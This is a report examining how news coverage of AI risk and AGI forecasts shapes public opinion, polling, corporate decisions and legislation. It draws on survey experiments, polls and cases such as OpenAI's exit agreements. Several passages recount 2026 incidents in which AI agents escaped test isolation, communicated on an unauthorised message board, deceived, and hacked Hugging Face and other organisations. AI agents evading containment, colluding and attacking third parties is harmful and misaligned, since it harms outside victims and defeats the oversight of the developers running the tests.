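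The experiments cannot settle how warnings of catastrophe affect institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also leaves that question open, though it treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence against the idea that such warnings simply distract individuals.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, now thinks he was wrong about both individual opinions and the coalitions that lobby on AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his explanation. Narayanan says that since the Biden administration's executive order of 2023, the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to work together. He changed his mind more than a year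 before the experiments appeared. His judgement is informed, but nobody has yet backed it with a count of hearings or grants. Researchers could compare committee time and funding for work on bias before and after an event such as the extinction statement of May 2023.

Mowshowitz suspects that in Washington, attention to present harms distracts from the risk of extinction, rather than the other way round. He argues that officials who dislike campaigns about bias now distrust the word "safety", which makes it harder to raise extinction with them, but he gives no data. A commenter on his essay noted that the published finding covers only how warnings of extinction affect worries about present harms, and that the reverse needs its own test. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about present harms, so their public data could help test this.

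### Frames, pictures and full articles

Earlier experiments on AI news tested framing more broadly. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read a sentence presenting AI as social progress that could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which listed dangers and ended with the warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

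The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see pictures of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly household robots, or the murderous machines of the Terminator and Avengers films, or to see no picture. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three answers into a single score from 0 to 4.

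| Sentence | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the gap between the progress and Pandora's box groups was statistically significant, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations). With just under 500 people in each group, the study could reliably detect differences of about 0.17 points. It would probably have missed a true effect as small as the 0.09-point gap between the Pandora's box group and the group that read neither sentence. Pictures made no difference alone but did in combination with text. Average support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the progress sentence with Siri and the Echo to 2.22 among those who saw the Pandora's box sentence with the film villains. Editors who illustrate stories about AI risk with a picture of the Terminator may therefore be strengthening the message, although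 the combined effect was also small.

In May 2024, another American survey experiment used mock news articles of just over 400 words, one on AI's benefits and one on its risks. About 3,000 people took part, including a control group that read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points, and the benefit article raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points among those who read the risk article and rose by 0.24 among those who read the benefit article. The risk article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the benefit article had no significant effect.

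These effects are large for a single article, but the study's design may explain part of them. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. If impatient people think differently about AI, the groups would have differed even if the article had no effect. The risk article was also mainly about surveillance, education, jobs and medical errors, so its effects can't be attributed to warnings of extinction.

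Readers may also respond to who gives a warning, not only to what it says. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed a preregistered experiment to separate the two effects. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied each message's content and source, then measured support for policies to regulate AI, partly through questions that come close to measuring behaviour. The messages covered racial bias in decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models. The experiment can therefore show how coverage of present harms affects support for regulation, but not how warnings of extinction affect it. Varying the source in the same way would be just as useful for studying those warnings, which often come from the heads of AI companies.

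As in the experiment with predicted dates, what the control group reads matters, and in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments it read nothing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) addresses this with a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages. Three were well-known warnings about technology. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, avoided AGI and existential risk. Comparing the warnings with this article isolates the effect of a warning better than comparing them with no passage.

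### Before and after a story

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants more public awareness of existential risks, tested how real journalism affected opinions about AI. It recruited 350 Americans, split them into seven groups of 50, and gave each group a different article or video. Before and after seeing it, participants rated their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 to 10 and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction.

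| Item | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 | 1.3 |

Every item raised both measures, but there was no control group. Someone who answers a question about extinction, reads an article about it and then answers the same question again can easily tell which way the answer is supposed to move. The questions alone may also prompt people to think about the subject for the first time. A second group that read an unrelated article between the two sets of questions would show how much of the rise came from being asked twice. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* summarises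 an earlier Observatory study that used the same design.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, but each outlet had published a different story, and testing the effect of trust would require putting the same article under different mastheads. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News, yet the Fox video raised extinction estimates about as much as The Economist did. The Observatory also miscalculated the rise in the share of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before reading anything. That share went from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, an increase of 78% rather than the reported 178%.

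*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same design at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise was largest among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

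About 180 people attended, and the 89 who answered both surveys had chosen to go to an evening event about the end of humanity. Their initial estimates were far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The speaker also helped write up the results, though he and Kestin acknowledged most of these limits themselves.

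*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test in which 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern before and after reading one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than stories with statistics. Answering twice affects readers of both kinds of story, so it cannot easily explain this difference. Extinction is difficult to present through an identifiable victim because reporters have no victims to interview.

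A real event may have some of the same effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in late July and in August, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By August the full extent of the Hugging Face incident had become public. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and practised deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story and found a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

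The change in the script suggests that evidence persuades people better than famous names do. But Engagious gives no scores and did not assign people to the two versions at random. It also changed other lines between the rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Engagious wanted to find a persuasive case for safety rules, and it describes the optimistic script it tested as full of weak arguments.

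### Why extinction comes last as a reason to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they found that messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked for the most and the least compelling.

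This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high mark. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than as worst. The scores are relative, though, so some theme has to come last. If messages about jobs persuaded 12% of people to sign a petition, messages about children 11% and messages about extinction 10%, the extinction messages would rank last although they worked nearly as well as the others. Trippenbach and colleagues also had no comparison group that read no messages, so their ranking cannot show that warnings of extinction fail to move people.

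Three messages on extinction are a small sample of what a writer could say about it, and one weak message can drag down a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a single line about an AI therapist, and without it the theme averaged about zero. The abstract's claim that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics" is also overstated. According to the paper's text, it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

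The researchers attribute the low score to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of comparable personal experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. Messages about jobs did well, but participants in the researchers' focus groups rarely connected employment with politics, even though they cared a great deal about it, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. People who choose a message about jobs in a survey may therefore not write to Congress.

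### Concern, policy views and action

These findings are compatible because concern, policy views and action are separate effects, and a warning can change one without much effect on the others.

| Outcome | Finding on warnings of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Concern | Rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 10 (Existential Risk Observatory) |
| Support for AI itself | No significant change compared with no message (Bingaman and colleagues) |
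| Support for specific safety rules | Present whether or not people feared catastrophe (Engagious) |
| Choice of a reason to act | Last of six themes (Trippenbach and colleagues) |

All four could be true of the same person. For example, a woman might read an article about extinction, and her concern rises from four to five. She still likes the AI that helps with her work. She already supported requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, so her view of that rule does not change. When asked what would make her write to her representative, she chooses her children as the reason.

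Support for regulation may also have little room to rise, since someone who already rates it seven out of seven cannot go higher. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows for this by asking respondents how far they agree that AI requires regulation before showing them anything, so that researchers can look separately at people whose support could still grow. Without that earlier question, a small average effect could mean either that the message failed or that most people already agreed with it.

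People may also need to believe that a policy would work before they support it. In one experiment, 1,200 Americans read a fearful, hopeful or mixed text about existential risk. The fearful text raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The hopeful text raised support for regulation the most, partly because it convinced people that regulation could be effective. This may help explain why the texts with predicted dates, described earlier, raised concern without changing people's views on policy. A reporter who explains what a proposed rule would do may change more minds about it than one who only describes the danger.

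### Reporting a risk that does not mobilise

Trippenbach and colleagues believe AI could cause extinction, but recommend talking to the public about jobs and children first. They hope that safety testing, independent audits and liability rules introduced to address everyday harms would later help against catastrophes. They also warn that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

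That is advice for campaigners, but others argue that the press should report a danger that may be real, whether or not readers respond. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the Nature editorial, takes its title from the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. If a newspaper learned that a bridge had a 5% chance of collapsing, it would print the story without first testing whether the news moved readers.

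The comparison can be challenged because engineers can inspect a bridge, while the 5% for AI is the median opinion of researchers who disagree widely. Hanna and Bender reject much of the science behind claims about powerful AI. They argue that too much of it comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics, and that nobody can reproduce many of the results. So the dispute is about how likely catastrophe is, and experiments on readers cannot answer that. The principle supports covering extinction but doesn't determine how much space the subject deserves. An editor could accept it and still run ten stories on present harms for each one on extinction.

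### From surveys to ordinary news

In all these studies except the one at Harvard, where the audience had chosen to come, researchers asked people to read, watch or listen to something. In daily life, most people scroll past such stories. If a story shifts its readers' opinions by five percentage points and one person in ten reads it, opinion across the whole public shifts by half a point. The people who read it may already be worried, and so have less room to change.

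Participants can often guess what a study is about, especially when they answer the same questions twice. Someone who has just read five headlines about catastrophe may also suspect what the researcher hopes to find. Paying people to fill in surveys may make them more willing to give the answers they think the researcher wants. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as donating part of the payment to a charity, would be more convincing evidence than ratings.

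Bingaman and colleagues and the Existential Risk Observatory both acknowledge that they measured only immediate reactions. A change in opinion may disappear within a week, or it may grow if the news keeps repeating the message. Only a later survey of the same people could show which happens.

Outside a survey, warnings compete with other messages. The opinions of people who read both of Bingaman's sentences fell between those of the two groups who read only one, though the differences were not significant. Politics could intensify this competition. If parties take opposite sides on AI, many readers may judge a warning by who repeats it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue.

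Almost all these opinions also predate the incidents of 2026. The Hoes and Gilardi participants answered in 2024, when a system that escaped its controls and attacked other companies was still hypothetical. Of the tests described here, only the August focus groups took place after such an event had become news. A randomised experiment could give half its participants an account of the Hugging Face incident and the other half an equally long story about a present harm, then ask both groups to rank their worries, and ask again a month later.

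## What AI reporting has changed in public opinion, companies and law

Experiments show how a text can affect people who are paid to read it. To study the effects of AI reporting outside experiments, researchers need polls that repeat a question for several years and records of what companies and governments did after particular stories appeared.

### Concern rose in 2023 and then levelled off

Since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest round, which surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

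| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 | −2 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 0 |

Nearly all of the national rise came between the surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. Since then, despite three years of heavy news coverage, the total has moved by no more than two points, which could be sampling error. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

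The national level of concern has stayed flat, but since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Each age group is much smaller than the full sample, so a single year's change in one group could be noise, but changes this large over three years probably aren't. Frightening news coverage would not by itself explain why concern fell in the older group.

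Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, and someone could answer it without having heard of AGI. Job fears have grown more steadily. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults now expect AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

Quinnipiac asked a different question and found a sharp recent rise where Pew found almost none. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) calls this "an 11% increase", but the rise was 11 percentage points, or 25%. A reader who took the phrase literally would conclude that the earlier figure was about 49.5%.

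The two polls can both be right, because Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of people choose. Someone in that group can become much more worried before switching to "more concerned", so Pew's question may miss a change that Quinnipiac's choice between harm and good would detect. The questions also differ in subject, since Quinnipiac asked about AI's effects on people's own lives, while Pew asked how AI's spread makes them feel.

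Polls from the autumn of 2026 cover more specific fears. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which respondents judged several possible consequences of AI's growth.

| Possible consequence | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
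| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction ranks lowest, but a third of adults see a high risk of it, a large share for an outcome that newspapers hardly mentioned before 2023. Democrats (40%) were more likely than Republicans (24%) to hold this view. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

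Each of these measurements was taken only once, so they show how worried people were after a summer of incidents but not how much the incidents or the reporting had changed their minds. They also don't show that people opposed the technology itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a September poll of 2,051 adults, in which most people worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative but very few wanted to stop AI completely.

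### Few people name AI as the country's main problem

The priority Americans give AI among national problems has changed much less than their concern about it. Every month Gallup asks at least 1,000 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, and the nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which at most 1% of people named in any month from January to September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

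The missing category could hide some answers about AI. An interviewer who hears "AI is taking our jobs" may record it under unemployment, which 1% named in September. Unusual answers go under "other", which had 5%. Even if every answer in all three categories had been about AI, the total would be 7%, less than a quarter of the figure for government.

This poll also cannot detect small changes. For July, Gallup (2026) reports 1,200 telephone interviews and a margin of error of ±4 points, which applies to answers near 50%. For an answer that 1% of people give, the equivalent margin is about 0.8 points. The technology category was below half a percent in July, or fewer than six respondents, and at 1% in August and September. The increase could be the first sign of AI becoming a national issue, or it could be chance, since a handful of extra respondents would be enough to produce it.

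The midterm elections in November give a different picture, mostly because the exit polls used a different question. AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, both of whom won, had made data centres central to their campaigns. But voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and about nine in ten did so for each of government corruption and the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

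Views on data centres are also a poor guide to views on AGI. Birnbaum reports that 65% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, none of which depends on when AI will match human ability. However, CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres. Local disputes over infrastructure such as power lines may bring AI into politics sooner than forecasts do.

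### Why the timing of the rise proves little

The rise in worry between Pew's two surveys fits the idea that coverage made people worried, but the surveys can't separate the effects of the many things that happened between them. These included the pause letter and the extinction statement, both from 2023, the spread of ChatGPT into homes and schools, the release of GPT-4, and the first stories about students cheating and office workers losing assignments.

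Later changes in public opinion are also hard to attribute to coverage. The Next Web (2026) reports that 21% of American workers use AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024, and that technology companies had cut more than 96,000 jobs during 2026. A 24-year-old who can't find a first job in software has a reason to worry whether or not she reads the news. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, would have alarmed people who heard about them from an employer rather than the press. Opinion can also influence coverage, because editors commission more stories about AI when readers are already anxious about it.

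Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't wouldn't solve this. In an invented example, half the population are office workers, of whom 70% follow AI news and 60% worry about AI. The other half are manual workers, of whom 30% follow the news and 40% worry. Suppose that within each half, following the news makes no difference to whether people worry. Then 54% of those who follow the news will worry, compared with 46% of those who don't, because followers are more likely to be office workers.

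CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in other respects. Fear of job losses may make people more pessimistic about AI in general, or general pessimism about AI may include pessimism about jobs. Either way, a researcher who left job fears out of the analysis could easily conclude that newspapers had caused worries that came from the labour market.

Randomly varying when outlets publish stories would give a better answer. The political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White did this with 48 mostly small US news outlets, which agreed to publish stories on subjects such as immigration and jobs in randomly chosen weeks. Public discussion of each subject was higher in weeks with the stories than in weeks without them. In a similar experiment on AGI, outlets could run their stories on a new forecast in randomly chosen weeks, with surveys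 of their readers before and after. This would measure the effect of a few extra stories, but not that of three years of coverage.

### What the search data say about the 2023 warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues claimed that the 2023 warnings had little visible effect on searches for "AI regulation". They based this on worldwide Google Trends data from August 2021 to September 2025, and the way Google presents such data makes the claim weaker than it looks.

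Google Trends shows each term as a share of all searches and scales the chart so that its highest point is 100. Trippenbach and colleagues put "AI regulation" on the same chart as "AI suicide", which had a very large peak. Suppose "AI suicide" reached 200 in every ten million searches, and "AI regulation" quadrupled from 0.4 to 1.6 after the extinction statement. On the shared chart, "AI regulation" would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 out of 100, and the line would look flat. On a chart of its own, "AI extinction" has a peak in late May 2023, when the statement came out.

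The choice of search terms also matters, because someone who wanted to know what governments were doing might have searched for "AI Act", "AI law" or the name of a bill. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the search data as "illustrative but limited" and recommend using surveys that follow people over time, or membership and donation figures from campaign groups.

So the data support only the narrower claim that the warnings didn't lead to lasting growth in searches for two phrases. They don't show that the warnings left opinion unchanged, and Pew found that concern rose 14 points over the same months, which is a reason to doubt that they did. The researchers also had some interest in finding that the old approach had failed, because they want campaigners to talk about everyday harms instead.

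### Four tests for crediting a story

A single decision is easier to trace to its causes than public opinion is, because a decision has a date and usually leaves documents. Four tests help to decide whether a news story deserves credit for a decision.

1. **The decision came after the story.** The clock should start when the reporter first asked for comment, because companies often act before publication.
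2. **The decision-makers cite the story.** A letter opening an inquiry, a court filing or a company statement may name it.
3. **The facts were not already public.** If they were, the decision-makers could have acted on them without the story.
4. **No other cause suffices.** A lawsuit, a resignation or a plan already under way might have produced the same decision.

Only the first test can rule out an effect completely. A story can fail the second test and still have had an effect, since companies seldom like to credit a reporter. The fourth is the hardest to pass because it requires judging what would have happened without the story.

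### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

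OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly confirmed the next day that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He apologised, and said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it. On 22 May Vox published a second report based on leaked documents, including company papers with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI these powers over equity. The following day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

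The case does well on the first three tests. Altman's post replied directly to the coverage. The documents were new to the public, though the general problem was already partly known. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had written online that he gave up a large sum rather than sign.

The fourth test is less clear. Altman said that OpenAI had been correcting its standard exit papers for about a month. If so, future leavers might have got better terms without Vox. But new paperwork doesn't free people who have already signed, and OpenAI offered to release them only after the reports. The order of events also suggests that Vox's reporting mattered. The first report brought an apology and an offer to help individuals who asked, and the second, which had more evidence, brought a general release. Two senior safety researchers had also resigned that week, one of them publicly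 criticizing the company, which added to the pressure. Vox can still fairly claim most of the credit for the release.

The effect on law is harder to establish. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and California's SB 53, which became law that autumn, includes such protections. By then current and former employees had published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, and whistleblowers had complained to the federal securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements. Vox's reports probably made each of these steps more likely, but each had other sufficient causes.

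### Meta's rules for chatbots

A Reuters investigation by Jeff Horwitz meets the tests more clearly than the Vox case. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley cited the report in a letter to Meta's chief executive opening an inquiry.

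Meta changed its rules after the reporter's questions but before the story was published on 14 August, so counting only what happened after publication would miss this effect. The rules were secret, and Meta itself gave the questions as its reason for changing them. An inquiry is a smaller result than a law, and it doesn't guarantee that children are safer, but the link between the story and both decisions is direct and documented.

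### Gemini and the value of a confirmation

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on breaches involving Google's Gemini models, and Google then confirmed them. The confirmation let regulators, customers and other reporters treat the breaches as fact without relying on the newspaper's sources.

It is also limited, because admitting that something happened doesn't change how a company tests or controls its models. To credit the Journal with a reform, someone would have to find a new procedure, a withdrawn product or an official inquiry, and then apply the four tests to it. Google may also have been close to speaking anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of their own models' breaches that summer, which made it harder for Google to stay silent. The Journal's report may therefore have affected only when the public found out.

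### What the Pulitzer Center claims for its fellows

The Pulitzer Center's *New Cohort of Fellows Will Ask the 'Tough Questions' About AI* (2025) announces eight new fellows and says that reporting by the 27 fellows the centre had supported since 2022 "has triggered policy reforms, sparked official inquiries". This is a causal claim, but none of the four tests can be applied to it because the announcement doesn't name a reform, inquiry, government body or date.

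The centre has been more specific elsewhere, citing new legislation in Brazil and the use of its fellows' evidence in lawsuits. Both should be documented. Members of Brazil's Congress attach a written justification to the bills they propose, so a bill influenced by an investigation might well mention it there. Lawyers list their evidence in court filings. A link to one such document would be enough to pass the second test, and the centre could easily add it to the announcement.

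A complaint that cites an article shows that a lawyer found the article useful, but the court may still dismiss the case. A bill that cites an investigation may never pass. For the fellow's work on the algorithm that decides who counts as poor in Peru, stronger evidence of an effect would be an official order that changes the formula or restores someone's benefits, dated after the reporter began asking questions.

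The claim is plausible, since stories about a faulty government system can show which office is able to repair it. But the centre has not given names and dates, so readers have only the word of an organisation that raises money partly by citing such results. Tarbell makes fewer claims of this sort, and NBC News's report on OpenAI's subpoenas is better known for the argument about its funding than for any decision that followed.

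### Incidents that companies disclosed first

Reporters did not uncover the best-known AI incident of 2026. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that attackers had entered its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, had probably carried out the attack during a test. The detailed evidence came from OpenAI and outside evaluators whose reports appeared on 26 August. METR, one of the evaluators, reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

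Agence France-Presse, Fortune and others carried these findings to people who would never read a technical report. That reach matters, but it was far from complete, since most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the incident. Coverage of the attack also fails the third test, because the victim, the company responsible and the evaluators made the facts public.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The discovery that its agents had attacked another company is enough to explain the pause. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. Publicity played a larger part in the inquiry, because a senator has more reason to act on something that voters have heard of, but Hawley could have learned the facts from OpenAI's own account.

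Anthropic's case followed the same order. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and newspapers reported the break-ins the next day.

Journalism may have more influence on such disclosures than this order suggests. A company that expects a leak has a reason to announce the news first in its own words, so reporters with good sources can prompt a disclosure before they write anything. Other motives are just as strong. The victim of an attack may go public, as Hugging Face did, and SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state of California. The announcements alone don't show which motive counted most.

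A company's account still needs checking, because the company decides which incidents to describe, how much of the record to release and what to call the cause. Reporters can compare the account with those of the victim and the evaluators, and ask what it leaves out. If they find something new and the company then changes course, the same four tests apply to that change.

### Looking for a decision that followed an AGI date

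The successful stories above, about a contract, a rulebook and a breach, each described something that an identifiable person or company did and could stop doing. OpenAI, for example, could release its former employees from their contracts in a day. A report that experts give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 doesn't identify anyone who has to answer for it or any immediate change that must be made.

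The tests are also somewhat biased against stories about forecasts, which nearly always fail the third test because forecasters publish their work. A fairer test would be whether the decision-maker learned of the forecast from the news. The tests miss slow effects entirely. If ten years of articles made legislators readier to believe that AGI is possible, no letter or bill would cite any one of them. There would also be no record of a student who chose nursing over accountancy after reading that AGI was five years away.

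Three public episodes come closest to a decision that changed because of reporting on AGI's timing.

The prime minister's direct access to the heads of AI companies is enough to explain the British government's decision to hold the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, without the months of alarming headlines that came before it. On 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and according to the government's own account they discussed existential threats. The statement also gave no date for AGI, so even if it inspired the summit, the government was responding to a warning about danger rather than a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

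In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027* itself but hadn't listened to Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo. Vance worried that China would not stop if the United States paused. Two months later the administration published a plan to speed up American AI development, the opposite of what Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted. There is no sign that the scenario, or the coverage of it, changed any policy.

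In the autumn of 2026, company heads warned that AI was advancing too quickly, and lawmakers began discussing how to respond. The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump, who had called such warnings a "hoax", met several of the executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. News coverage brought the warnings to the public and probably made the meeting more urgent. But the executives could speak to the president directly, and they were reacting to incidents and to what their newest models could do.

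The clearest change that reporting on AGI's timing has produced is very small. The AI Futures Project changed its website's default settings after newspapers mistook Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's.
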